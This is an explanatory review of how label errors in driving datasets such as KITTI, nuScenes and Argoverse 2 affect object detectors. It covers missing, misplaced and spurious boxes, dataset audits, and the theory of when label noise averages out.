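# Label errors in driving datasets and how well perception systems generalise

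## How a driving detector learns from labels, and how labels go wrong

A perception system is the part of a self-driving or driver-assistance car that turns camera images, laser scans (lidar) and radar echoes into a list of nearby objects and their positions. Its core is an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each vehicle, person or sign and gives the box a class and a score. To create training examples, people or other models mark the objects in recorded drives. These marks are called labels or annotations, and training adjusts the network until its output resembles them. Former employees told Reuters (2026) that Tesla's labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the company launched robotaxis in Austin, Texas.

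Labels can be wrong or missing. Label noise is any difference between the labels in a training set and the correct ones, and researchers disagree about how much harm it does. One side holds that a few errors among millions of examples cancel out. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers, networks that assign one class to a whole picture, on data in which random labels far outnumbered correct ones. On handwritten digits, a network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly after training with 100 random labels for every correct one. They argued that "noisy labels roughly cancel out", which leaves a small but usable signal. By the time of *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, a study of errors in test data, the belief that deep learning is naturally robust to label noise had become common.

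People who build driving systems tend to worry more about label errors. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, drew on work at an autonomous-vehicle development centre and warned that errors from labelling vendors "can lead to downstream safety risks". They rated objects that labellers miss entirely as the worst kind of error, which in their view gives the car blind spots. As an example, they showed a truck within 25 metres of the recording car that had no label in a public driving dataset.

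These two positions rest on different evidence. Rolnick and colleagues measured the effect of artificial, random errors on classifiers, which do not have to find objects. Kang and colleagues documented real errors in driving data, but an unlabelled truck in a training set does not necessarily mean that the trained detector will miss trucks. *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets* addresses the question more directly. It relabelled part of KITTI, a widely used German driving dataset, under three different sets of criteria and tested three detectors. Removing clear errors helped only some of the detectors to predict real objects.

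### From a labelled box to a training signal

Whether errors cancel depends on how training uses a label. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) set out a scheme that many later detectors broadly follow. The network converts the image into a coarse grid of about 2,400 positions. At each position it uses nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes roughly 20,000 candidates per image. For every anchor it predicts the probability that the box holds an object and a correction to the box's position and size.

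Training compares these predictions with the labels, so each anchor needs a correct answer. That answer depends on intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a labelled car is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and an anchor of the same size is 20 pixels to its right, they share 4,000 square pixels and together cover 6,000, so their IoU is 0.67. An anchor counts as an object if its IoU with any labelled box is above 0.7, or if it has the highest IoU of all anchors with a labelled box. Otherwise, it counts as background if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. Training ignores the remaining anchors, including the one in this example if another anchor fits the car better.

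The network then minimises a loss, a number that grows as predictions depart from the right answers:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Lclass(pᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/M) Σᵢ yᵢ Lbox(tᵢ, uᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that anchor i holds an object, and the label yᵢ is 1 for an object and 0 for background. The predicted and labelled box coordinates are tᵢ and uᵢ. N and M are scaling constants, and λ balances the class and box parts. The class part is a log loss, equal to −ln pᵢ if the label is "object" and −ln(1 − pᵢ) if it is "background". The factor yᵢ makes the box part zero for background anchors, since they have no correct box.

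A second stage takes the most promising regions, typically a few hundred, and classifies each as background or as an object such as a car or pedestrian. Training usually uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5. A region whose IoU with a labelled box exceeds the threshold takes that box's class, and every other region becomes background. Newer detectors match predictions to labels by other rules, but in ordinary training a prediction that matches no label still counts as background.

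### Why a missing label does more than waste an example

If a labeller overlooks a parked car, even a region that fits the car perfectly overlaps no labelled box. Training then treats that region as background and penalises the detector for finding the car. *SparseDet* (2022), a method for training on incomplete labels, is motivated by this problem. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, trace it to the assumption in the standard loss that unlabelled regions contain no objects.

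If the detector gives the overlooked car a probability of 0.9, the class loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. With a label in place it would have been −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The gradient of log loss with respect to the network's raw output is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a labelled car and 0 otherwise. The missing label therefore gives a gradient of 0.9, which pushes the score down, while a correct label would have given a gradient of −0.1, which pushes it up. This means that a detector already good at recognising cars receives the largest wrong corrections. *Self driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians cyclists*, from the security company Sophos, describes what the detector learns from a missing label as "that blob of pixels is *not* a cyclist".

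*Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (Wu, Bodla and colleagues, 2018) separates the effect of this false lesson from the effect of having fewer examples. The researchers deleted labels at random from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and trained a detector in two ways. One run treated the regions on deleted objects as background, as would happen in practice, and the other skipped them. With all labels, the detector's mean average precision, a summary score on which higher is better, was 81.28. With 30% of labels deleted, it was 76.75 in the ordinary run and 79.26 when training skipped the affected regions. About 2.0 of the 4.5 points lost therefore came from having fewer examples and 2.5 from the false lesson. With half the labels deleted, the scores were 69.11 and 74.54, and the false lesson accounted for a little under half of the 12-point loss.

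Missing labels harm the detector mostly in its second stage. The first stage samples a small number of anchors from many thousands, and few of those lie on an unlabelled object. Wu and colleagues found that deleting 30% of the first stage's labels made no difference to the detector. The second stage receives regions that already look like objects, including unlabelled cars. Some common training techniques make the damage worse because they concentrate on background regions that are hard for the detector to classify, and an unlabelled car is treated as a very hard background region.

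Missing labels may harm single-stage detectors, which skip the proposal step and classify everything at once, more than two-stage detectors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe two-stage designs as more robust in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*. But in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues found that single-stage designs were more robust in images with many objects, across several kinds of error, so robustness does not depend on design alone.

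### Types of error and patterns of noise

Chadwick and Newman (2019), in *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, note that a box may be missing, spurious, misplaced or the wrong size, or may carry the wrong class. Each error affects the loss differently. A wrong class, such as a bus labelled as a truck, corrupts the class part of the loss but not the box part. A misplaced box corrupts the target position, and if it is far enough off, regions that fit the real object fall below the IoU threshold and are treated as background. A spurious box trains the detector to see something that is not there. Chan and colleagues give the example of a street lamp labelled as a traffic light, which could lead a car to brake for a red light that does not exist.

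Sometimes it is unclear which label is correct. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists in Europe and the UK. The specialists described annotators disagreeing over whether a vehicle was a car, a truck or a van, and over whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter at all. So some of the errors an audit counts are differences in labelling convention.

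How the errors are spread over the data matters as much as their type. Here y is the true class of an object, x is its appearance and K is the number of classes.

- Uniform noise strikes every example at the same rate ε and picks any other class at random, each with probability ε/(K − 1). A software fault that scrambles one class tag in fifty, whether the object is a lorry or a stop sign, would produce it.
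- Class-dependent noise has a rate and direction that depend on y but not on x. An instruction sheet that leaves "van" undefined, so that a fixed share of vans of every kind become cars, would produce it.
- Feature-dependent noise has a rate that depends on x. Labellers who overlook distant cyclists more often than near ones produce it.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that classifiers tolerate uniform and class-dependent noise up to a tipping point, while even small amounts of feature-dependent noise can do significant damage. Rolnick and colleagues did not test feature-dependent noise, since their errors depended only on an image's class and not on the image itself. Wu and colleagues deleted boxes at random, which is also class-dependent noise because objects become background at a fixed rate and background never becomes objects.

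In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel four datasets, including KITTI and the street-scene collection Cityscapes. Missing boxes were the most common error in all four. These errors were feature-dependent, since the missed objects were mainly small, partly hidden or crowded together.

### Scores, thresholds and five detections

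A detection counts as correct if its class matches a labelled object and its box overlaps that object's box enough, usually with an IoU of at least 0.5. Suppose a detector makes five pedestrian detections in test images that contain four pedestrians. The table ranks the detections by score and updates precision and recall at each row. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the four pedestrians found so far.

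| Score | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. With the usual step-shaped smoothing, precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero, because the detector misses the fourth pedestrian. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes.

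A car on the road uses a single point on the curve, set by its operating threshold. It treats any detection that scores above this threshold as real. At a threshold of 0.5, this detector reports four objects and finds three of the four pedestrians, so its miss rate (one minus recall) is 0.25.

Label noise can change the miss rate without changing AP. If labellers skip 30% of pedestrians at random, the score that minimises the log loss for an unmistakable pedestrian is about 0.7 instead of 1. Suppose all five scores shrink by that factor, to 0.67, 0.63, 0.49, 0.42 and 0.21. The ranking is the same, so AP stays at 0.69, but only two detections now exceed the threshold of 0.5, and the miss rate doubles to 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 restores the original miss rate. Wu and colleagues observed this pattern in their detector, whose scores fell but stayed in largely the same order, and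 they advised engineers to reset the threshold for each class.

If labellers skip mainly distant pedestrians, and the pedestrian detected at 0.60 is distant, the detection's score might fall to 0.25, below both false alarms. AP would fall only from 0.69 to 0.65, but any threshold low enough to detect that pedestrian would also let in both false alarms.

### What it means to generalise

Generalisation is performance on data that the network did not see in training, and the word covers three quite different tests.

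The easiest test uses new images from the same source. Chadwick and Newman, for example, split KITTI's 7,481 labelled images and kept 1,122 for testing. Such a test can miss errors because the same people, following the same instructions, usually labelled both the training and test images. If they left out distant cyclists everywhere, the test won't penalise a detector for ignoring them. When Penquitt and colleagues replaced the original test labels with their own, detectors' scores changed noticeably, although their ranking stayed largely the same.

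A detector faces a harder test when it is moved to a different city, season or sensor. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) compared 265 datasets and found wide differences in sensors, weather, and how far from the car the labelled boxes extend. Lidar returns become sparser with distance, and fog degrades both lidar and cameras. A difference between the training data and the data a detector meets in use is called distribution shift, and it can make the detector perform worse even when all its labels are correct. A specialist told Saeeda and colleagues that most datasets show sunny conditions and that models then struggle in rain or at night. A former Tesla employee gave Reuters a similar account, saying "You can't get creative outside of that" about the Austin service, whose software the company had trained for a restricted zone.

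Rare objects are a separate problem, even on familiar streets. Former Tesla labellers told Reuters that specific teams worked on the software's trouble with school buses. If a dataset held only 90 school buses, 30 missing labels would remove a third of the examples, while the same number would hardly matter among 100,000 cars. A score averaged over all objects would barely show any resulting drop in performance on school buses.

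### How large a loss matters

There is no agreed standard for when a drop in performance is meaningful, but it should at least exceed the variation between training runs. In Chadwick and Newman's tests on KITTI, adding a spurious box to a quarter of the images lowered AP for cars from 0.629 to 0.560, while adding one to half of the images lowered it only to 0.587. The extra noise is unlikely to have improved the detector, so a difference of about 0.03 in that set-up may be due to chance.

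Researchers can also judge the effect of label errors against the gap in scores between rival detectors. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test on Argoverse 2, a driving dataset, in which realistic random errors in the box labels worsened a leading detector's scores by more than the margin that had put it in first place. The test added errors only to the labels used for scoring and left the detector unchanged, so the result shows how far bad labels can distort a measurement. The paper offers only a conjecture that errors in training labels would worsen scores by a similar amount.

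For a car, the kind of mistake a detector makes matters more than its average score. Chan and colleagues changed the class of 10% of the labels in a set of traffic images and retrained a detector on them. Its mAP fell only from 0.43 to 0.39, but in one test image it now mistook a person for a train. The researchers then used a measure that leaves out objects the original detector had already got wrong and penalises confusion between broad categories, such as people and vehicles, more heavily than confusion within one. On that measure, the score fell from 0.49 to 0.34. The figures most directly related to safety are the miss rates for people and vehicles in the car's path, at the detection threshold the car uses.

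## Audits of driving datasets

An audit compares a dataset's labels with a more careful inspection of the same recordings. Audits of driving data have found missing objects, misplaced boxes and boxes that contain no object. Most find that the same kinds of object are mislabelled in the same way, so a large dataset may not compensate for these errors as it might if they were random.

### Unlabelled objects in the Lyft data

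Kang and colleagues, from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, looked for objects that labellers had missed completely. They audited Lyft Level 5, a public collection of lidar and camera recordings, and an internal dataset. Commercial vendors had labelled and checked both.

Inspecting every frame by hand costs too much, so the researchers built Fixy, a tool that ranks likely missing labels for a human auditor. Fixy first learns from existing labels which box volumes and speeds are common for each class of object. A lidar detector then processes the scenes under audit, and Fixy links the detector's boxes across frames into tracks, each following one object over time. It discards very short tracks and any that overlap a human label, then scores the rest by how plausible they look.

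The score is the average logarithm of the likelihoods. In a worked example, the detector reports an unlabelled truck in two successive frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If the likelihoods of those values are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3, or −1.17. A track with an unusual size or speed scores lower. The auditor sees the highest-scoring tracks first, because a plausible object without a label is probably a real one that the labellers missed.

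The researchers searched all 46 scenes of Lyft's validation set by hand and found errors in 32. Some of the vehicles missing from the labels were moving and within 20 metres of the recording car. In the Lyft data, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions were real omissions, compared with at most 39% for an earlier rule-based method. The researchers also exhaustively checked one 15-second scene from the internal dataset and found 24 missing tracks. Fixy ranked 18 of these among its top ten suggestions for their class.

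Neither result gives an error rate, because the Lyft figure counts a scene with one missing car the same as a scene with twenty, and the internal figure comes from a single scene. The researchers also found only one case in which labellers had marked an object in some frames and skipped it in another. When labellers missed an object, they usually missed it for as long as it was in view, so a detector would train on a run of nearly identical errors with no correct frames to offset them.

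Kang and colleagues also say that the detector trained on their internal data did better than the public one trained on Lyft data. They credit this mainly to cleaner labels, since expert auditors had already checked the internal training set. The comparison can't separate the effect of label quality from other differences, because the two datasets differ in object classes, sampling rate and sensor layout, and each detector was tested on different scenes. The figures they present with this claim measure the share of suggested errors that were real, which tends to be higher where errors are plentiful. For the internal data, they measured this on a scene that had already failed an audit. A fair test would train one detector design twice on the same recordings, once with the vendor's labels and once with audited ones, and score both versions on the same audited test set.

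### Boxes in the wrong place

A label can have the right class and size but the wrong position. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, by researchers from the truck maker Traton and two Swedish universities, traces one such error to the timing of lidar. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds per sweep, but a dataset gives all the boxes in that sweep a single reference time. If a car is moving at 30 metres per second and the laser hits it 30 milliseconds after the reference time, the points lie 0.9 metres ahead of where the car was at that time. The researchers concluded that labellers had fitted boxes to the points without allowing for this movement.

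To measure the error, they estimated each object's speed, acceleration and turning rate over a sequence of frames. They then shifted its lidar points to their estimated positions at the reference time, and searched for boxes that fitted the shifted points and followed a physically possible path. They used the distance between the original and corrected boxes as their estimate of the labelling error.

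The researchers did this for ten sequences from each of three datasets: Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes (recorded from trucks) and a proprietary set. The table covers objects moving at least 3 metres per second and gives the spread of the errors as three standard deviations.

| Dataset | Average speed | Spread along direction of travel | Spread across it | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
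| Argoverse 2 | 11.1 m/s | 1.36 m | 0.55 m | too far ahead |
| MAN TruckScenes | 13.6 m/s | 2.54 m | 1.19 m | too far behind |
| Proprietary | 15.6 m/s | 2.17 m | 0.69 m | too far behind |

The largest errors reached about 2.5 metres. Errors grew with the object's speed but not with its distance. Their direction depends on when the lidar scans the object relative to the reference time. In Argoverse 2, all laser returns come at or after the reference time, which puts boxes too far ahead. In the other two datasets, the sweep begins before the reference time and the lidar scans the busiest lanes during that early part, which puts boxes too far behind. Because the errors within each dataset tend to go in one direction, adding more boxes does not average them out.

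These sizes depend on the correction being right, as there was no independent record of the vehicles' true positions. The corrected boxes contained 18% to 30% more of the shifted points than the originals, but the method searches for boxes that contain more of those points, so some of that gain comes from the search itself. The ten Argoverse 2 sequences were also the ones with the fastest traffic, and parked cars have no timing error of this kind.

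To test the benchmark, the researchers randomly moved Argoverse 2's validation boxes by amounts that matched this spread. The AP of VoxelNeXt, the leading detector, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. This 4.5-point loss was about twice its 2.3-point lead over the previous leader, which had scored 28.2 on the original labels. VoxelNeXt's average position error rose from 0.46 to 0.65 metres.

The researchers did not score the previous leader on the altered labels, so the test does not show that the ranking would change. The injected errors were also random, while the real ones are biased in one direction. If training and validation labels share that bias, a detector could learn the offset and report cars in the wrong place on the road without lowering its benchmark score.

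### Boxes around nothing, and boxes open to dispute

In *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, University of Warwick researchers inspected camera labels in KITTI and nuScenes, another widely used driving dataset. They sorted the errors into four groups: vehicles with no box, boxes with no vehicle, boxes that fit badly, and boxes drawn around the full extent of a partly hidden vehicle.

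They then examined KITTI MoSeg, a subset of 1,449 frames, in detail and judged 612 of its boxes (8.2%) incorrect. These boxes enclosed no vehicle, enclosed a fully hidden one or duplicated another box. The subset's image labels come from KITTI's 3D labels, and a car in the 3D scene can be invisible to the camera. *AutoVDC* (2025), which describes an automatic label checker, lists 39 wrong labels in KITTI test images. They include similar mistakes, badly placed boxes and a van labelled as a car.

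About 10% of the labels were still open to interpretation after the Warwick team had written rules for them. One rule allowed an error of 3 pixels at the edge of a box, but adding 3 pixels to both the width and height of the smallest permitted box, 15 pixels square, makes its area 44% larger. Another required 20% of a vehicle to be visible, which an annotator can only estimate when the rest is hidden. The rules were also hard to apply to cars seen through the windows of other cars.

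The number of missing labels an audit reports can change more than threefold depending on which omissions it counts. Penquitt and colleagues found 17,371 missing boxes when they relabelled KITTI's training images, but only 4,933 lay outside the "don't care" regions, where KITTI's makers had chosen not to label objects. Omissions inside those regions matter only if training treats the regions as background.

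### Why labels go wrong

Distance is one cause of missing labels, because far-away objects return few laser points or none. In *Far3Det*, Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues (2022) checked the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes for missing labels beyond 50 metres. They inspected 20 random frames per scene and rejected the scene if any frame lacked labels for more than two distant objects. Only 38 scenes passed. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour needs about 60 metres to stop, so some of these objects matter for braking. The omissions clustered by scene, probably because one annotator usually labels a whole scene and works consistently.

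Occlusion leads to size errors as well as omissions. In *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information*, Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026) used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to identify a vehicle's make and model and supply its factory dimensions. In data from the self-driving company Aurora, the lidar reached only the rear half of one sport utility vehicle, and the vehicle's label was 0.62 metres too short. This example shows that size errors can be substantial when part of a vehicle is hidden, although the Traton study assumed that they were far smaller than position errors.

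Labelling conventions also differ between datasets. Chen and colleagues found a Toyota Prius in the Waymo Open Dataset whose box was 0.4 metres wider than the car because it included the mirrors. Aurora's labellers leave out small mirrors. A detector trained on one dataset and tested on the other would appear to get widths wrong even if every labeller had followed instructions.

Labelling instructions can cause errors. Specialists interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues described 140-page guidelines and a US-made list of classes that omitted trams. Carmakers' requirements passed through several companies and could reach annotators incomplete or altered. Annotators often did not know what the labels were for, and some approved a tool's suggested labels too readily. One specialist recalled that labellers had systematically mislabelled certain subsets, such as red cars. The interviews explain how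 errors arise but cannot establish how often each cause occurs.

Limited review lets errors through. One specialist told Saeeda and colleagues that checking everything by hand was not economically viable. Thorough review is also slow. For *SearchAD* (2026), a dataset of rare objects, annotators spent more than a minute on each image on average, every image was reviewed at least twice, and the project took eight months. The dataset's makers checked a random 10% themselves and required more than 98% accuracy in each batch, though at 98% a million labels could still include 20,000 wrong ones.

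Checking only a sample takes less work, but *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) notes, for railway data, that a poorly chosen sample can give a seriously wrong estimate of quality. The risk is greater when errors cluster by scene, since the result then depends on which scenes the reviewer checks. Reviewers also miss errors. Fixy found a motorcycle close to the recording car, in view for less than a second, that both the vendor and Kang and colleagues' first audit had missed.

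### From counting errors to measuring harm

Automatic audits tend to undercount errors because they rely on detectors that also miss objects. Fixy can flag an unlabelled object only if its detector finds it. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), a study of pedestrians in KITTI, detectors rarely predicted the small objects that labellers most often miss, because they had seen few in training. Penquitt and colleagues tested several error-finding methods against real errors they had found by relabelling. The best method overall ranked detections that matched no label by the detector's confidence. At its best setting, it found 62% of the errors in KITTI and 44% of those in Cityscapes, where only 28% of its suggestions were correct.

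Even a complete count of label errors would not show how much they harm a trained detector. Gupta and colleagues found that 15.6% of the labelled objects in nuScenes' training set had no laser points. nuScenes leaves such objects out of its scoring by default. About a third of them were clearly visible to the cameras. Adding these visible objects to the training data hardly improved the detectors. The researchers suggested that the additions, at most 5% of all labels, were too few to matter.

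The Warwick team trained its three detectors on KITTI MoSeg's original labels and on each of the three relabelled versions. On the two most carefully labelled test sets, all three detectors did best after training on the most complete version, in which an annotator had marked every vehicle they could identify. That version also had more boxes and more small vehicles, so the gain may come from extra examples as well as from fewer mistakes.

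Deleting the incorrect boxes from the training labels helped Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 but lowered DETR's mAP by 0.03 to 0.04, whichever labels the team used for testing. The researchers suggested that DETR, which needs a lot of training data, may have done worse because it had fewer boxes to train on, or that the wrong boxes may have helped it to generalise. The team deleted the same boxes for all three detectors, so the number of errors alone could not have predicted the effect on any of them.

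## Theory: which label errors average out

In theory, the effect of label errors depends on how they change the mix of labels among objects that look alike, not just on how many errors there are. A network that minimises log loss on plentiful data learns how often each label occurs for each appearance. If labellers call 20% of the objects with a certain look "truck", the network learns to give "truck" a probability of 0.2. Random errors bring these frequencies closer together but leave the correct class the most common. If errors make a wrong class the most common, the network learns the wrong answer, and learns it more precisely from a larger dataset.

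### How errors mix the true probabilities

Let pₖ(x) be the true probability that an object of appearance x belongs to class k. It can be below 1, because the image may not show enough of a distant or half-hidden vehicle to identify it. Let Tⱼₖ(x) be the probability that a labeller gives class k to an object of appearance x whose true class is j. The probability of label k is then

qₖ(x) = Σⱼ Tⱼₖ(x) pⱼ(x)

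In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen and colleagues work out what this formula implies for each pattern of noise. Under uniform noise at a rate ε, with K classes, it becomes

qₖ(x) = ε/(K − 1) + [1 − Kε/(K − 1)] pₖ(x)

Suppose a vehicle is a car with probability 0.7, a truck with probability 0.2 and a van with probability 0.1, and labellers are wrong 30% of the time. The label is then "car" with probability 0.535, "truck" with probability 0.26 and "van" with probability 0.205. The lead of "car" over "truck" shrinks from 0.5 to 0.275, but the order of the three classes stays the same.

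The order holds as long as the bracket in the formula is positive, which means ε is below (K − 1)/K. This threshold is 67% for three classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. At the threshold, every label is equally common whatever the true class, so the labels carry no information. Above it, the correct label is the least common. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on artificial points in up to ten classes, with 100 training points per class. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test points stayed high until the error rate reached roughly the predicted threshold, then fell steeply.

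Label errors can average out at very high rates only when there are many classes. A detector first chooses between just two, object and background, so even random errors average out only if they affect fewer than half the labels.

### A proof for uniform noise

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain deep networks reach the lowest possible error under uniform noise, which they call symmetric. They start by solving the last formula for the true probability:

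pₖ(x) = [qₖ(x) − ε/(K − 1)] / [1 − ε − ε/(K − 1)]

Below the tipping point the denominator is positive, so pₖ(x) rises whenever qₖ(x) rises. The most frequent label is therefore also the most probable true class, and the network can predict it even if ε is unknown.

The proof also requires the network to be a consistent estimator, meaning that its estimates converge on the real label frequencies as the dataset grows without limit. Earlier work had proved this property for some networks, including some with more parameters than training examples, provided that the engineer chooses suitable starting weights, step size and number of training steps.

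The result therefore assumes uniform errors, a rate below the tipping point, a consistent network and unlimited data. It does not give an error rate for a dataset of a particular size. Ordinary training does not guarantee consistency, but Priebe and colleagues did not enforce it in their image tests, and accuracy still held up until the rate of label errors was close to the predicted limit.

### Errors that favour one class

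Class-dependent errors have a lower tipping point if they concentrate on a few wrong classes. When the errors spread evenly over s wrong classes, the tipping point is s/(s + 1), however many classes the dataset has. If labellers mistake vans only for cars, s is 1 and the tipping point is 50%. At an error rate of 40%, an unmistakable van is still labelled "van" six times out of ten. At 60%, "car" is the more common label, and a network that has learned the label frequencies perfectly will call the van a car. The synthetic tests by Oyen and colleagues followed this rule.

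The 50% limit applies only to objects whose class is unambiguous. Suppose a half-hidden vehicle is a van with probability 0.6 and a car with probability 0.4, and labellers mark 20% of vans as cars but label every car correctly. The vehicle is then labelled "van" with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and "car" with probability 0.52, so "car" is the more likely label even though the vehicle is more likely to be a van.

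In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved the general version of both results. If the classes never overlap in appearance, label errors leave the best classifier unchanged exactly when the correct label remains the most common one for every class and appearance. If the classes may overlap in any way, the best classifier stays the same only when the errors fall evenly on all the wrong classes. The error rate can then differ from one appearance to another, as long as it stays below the tipping point.

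A formula that Priebe and colleagues quote from earlier work puts a size on the harm for two classes. If labellers mislabel one class at rate a and the other at rate b, both below 50%, a network that ignores the errors can end up with

1 + 2|a − b| / [1 − 2 max(a, b)]

times the lowest possible error. With 20% of vans labelled as cars and no cars labelled as vans, the factor is 1.67. It falls to 1 when the two rates are equal, because the errors then push in both directions with the same force. An engineer who knows the rates can also remove the harm by correcting the learned probabilities.

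### Errors that depend on appearance

Oyen and colleagues also compared five patterns of feature-dependent noise, each with the same overall error rate. The most harmful pattern gave points far from any class boundary the label of their next most likely class. It lowered accuracy significantly at error rates of 10% and 20%, far below the tipping points for the other kinds of noise. An overall error rate of 10% can occur when nearly every label is wrong in a region that holds a tenth of the data. The network then learns the wrong label for that region and draws a false boundary around it.

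The researchers designed this pattern to do as much damage as possible, so it represents a worst case, not a typical dataset. They expect real labellers to make most of their mistakes on ambiguous examples near the boundaries, where errors do less harm. The gap between feature-dependent and class-dependent noise seemed to narrow in their tests with more classes.

Zhu and colleagues showed that errors of this kind can set a floor under a classifier's error rate. For each appearance, they measure how much of the correct class's lead survives in the labels. If an object certainly belongs to one class, and its labels are 60% correct, 30% a second class and 10% a third, the lead has shrunk from 1 to 0.3, and the signal is 0.3. Where a wrong label is the most common, the signal is zero. Let δ be the share of objects whose signal is no higher than some level κ, and n the number of training examples.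 In the worst case, every learning method that sees only the noisy labels exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

δ(K − 1)/K + c/(κ√n)

where c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the dataset grows. The first does not contain n, so no amount of data from the same labellers removes it. With ten classes and a δ of 4%, the floor is 3.6 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also proved that a method which simply ignores the noise comes close to this limit. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reports a similar floor for two classes, proportional to the noise level.

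The error floor can be low even when many labels are wrong. In one set of small photographs, people mislabelled 40% of the images, yet Zhu and colleagues estimated that the label people were most likely to give was wrong for at most about 4% of the images. They present this as a conjecture because they had to estimate the label probabilities with trained classifiers.

Label errors are not harmful merely because they depend on appearance. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) considers two classes whose labels flip in both directions at the same rate f(x) for each input x. If f(x) is below 50% everywhere, the best classifier with a threshold of 0.5 is unchanged, however much the rate varies.

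This result does not cover driving detectors, for two reasons. Labellers who miss objects flip labels only from object to background. Engineers also choose thresholds other than 0.5, and Menon and colleagues showed that a true probability above t then corresponds to a learned probability above t + f(x)(1 − 2t), where f(x) is the labellers' error rate on input x. For a threshold of 0.3, the matching learned threshold is 0.32 where labellers err 5% of the time and 0.46 where they err 40% of the time, so no single threshold works for both.

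### What missing labels do to a detector's score

For the choice between object and background, the mixing formula has two parts. Let p(x) be the true probability that a region holds an object, m(x) the omission rate for objects of that appearance, and a(x) the rate at which labellers draw boxes around nothing. Menon and colleagues derive the equivalent of

q(x) = [1 − m(x)] p(x) + a(x) [1 − p(x)]

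Yang and colleagues argue that the boxes in detection datasets are usually right and that the absence of a box is the unreliable part. Setting a(x) to zero leaves

q(x) = [1 − m(x)] p(x)

Suppose a share q of similar regions have labels and the detector scores them all at s. The average gradient of the log loss is then q(s − 1) + (1 − q)s, which equals s − q. The upward and downward corrections balance when s = q, so training drives the score towards q.

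If labellers miss 30% of objects of every kind, the detector gives an object with a true probability of 0.95 a score of 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665, which is below a threshold of 0.7. As in the earlier example with five detections, the ranking and the AP do not change, and lowering the threshold fixes the problem. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) notes that dividing each score by the share of objects that have labels, here 0.7, recovers the true probability.

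If the omission rate varies with appearance, the scores do not all shrink by the same factor. In the table below, the patch is a shape beside the road that is a cyclist slightly less than half the time.

| Region | True probability | Omission rate | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near car | 0.95 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Distant cyclist | 0.95 | 60% | 0.38 |
| Ambiguous patch | 0.47 | 5% | 0.45 |

The distant cyclist now ranks below the patch, although the cyclist is twice as likely to be real, and changing the threshold cannot correct the order. An engineer could correct it by dividing each score by 1 − m(x), but would need an audit to learn how often labellers miss each kind of object.

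More data does not correct this error. With n independent examples, the standard error of the learned frequency is √(q(1 − q)/n). For the distant cyclist, it falls from 0.015 with 1,000 examples to 0.0005 with 1,000,000, but the estimate converges to 0.38 instead of the correct value of 0.95.

Even this gain in precision is smaller in practice, because the formula assumes that labellers label each example independently. Kang and colleagues found that labellers who miss an object usually miss it for as long as it is in view. If each cyclist appears in 100 frames, a million examples contain only 10,000 independent decisions, and the standard error is 0.005.

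### When the ranking survives

Uneven omission can leave the ranking intact. Bekker and Davis describe a case in which labellers miss more ambiguous objects more often, and nothing else affects the miss rate. Suppose labellers miss 5% of objects with a true probability of 0.95 and 30% of those with a true probability of 0.6. The learned scores are 0.90 and 0.42, which are in the right order. The order is always preserved in this case because the learned score is the true probability multiplied by the labelling rate, and the more probable object has the higher value of both. Menon and colleagues proved a similar result for errors in both directions, provided that the errors peak where the two classes are hardest to tell apart and that the difference between the two error rates does not grow as an object becomes more recognisable.

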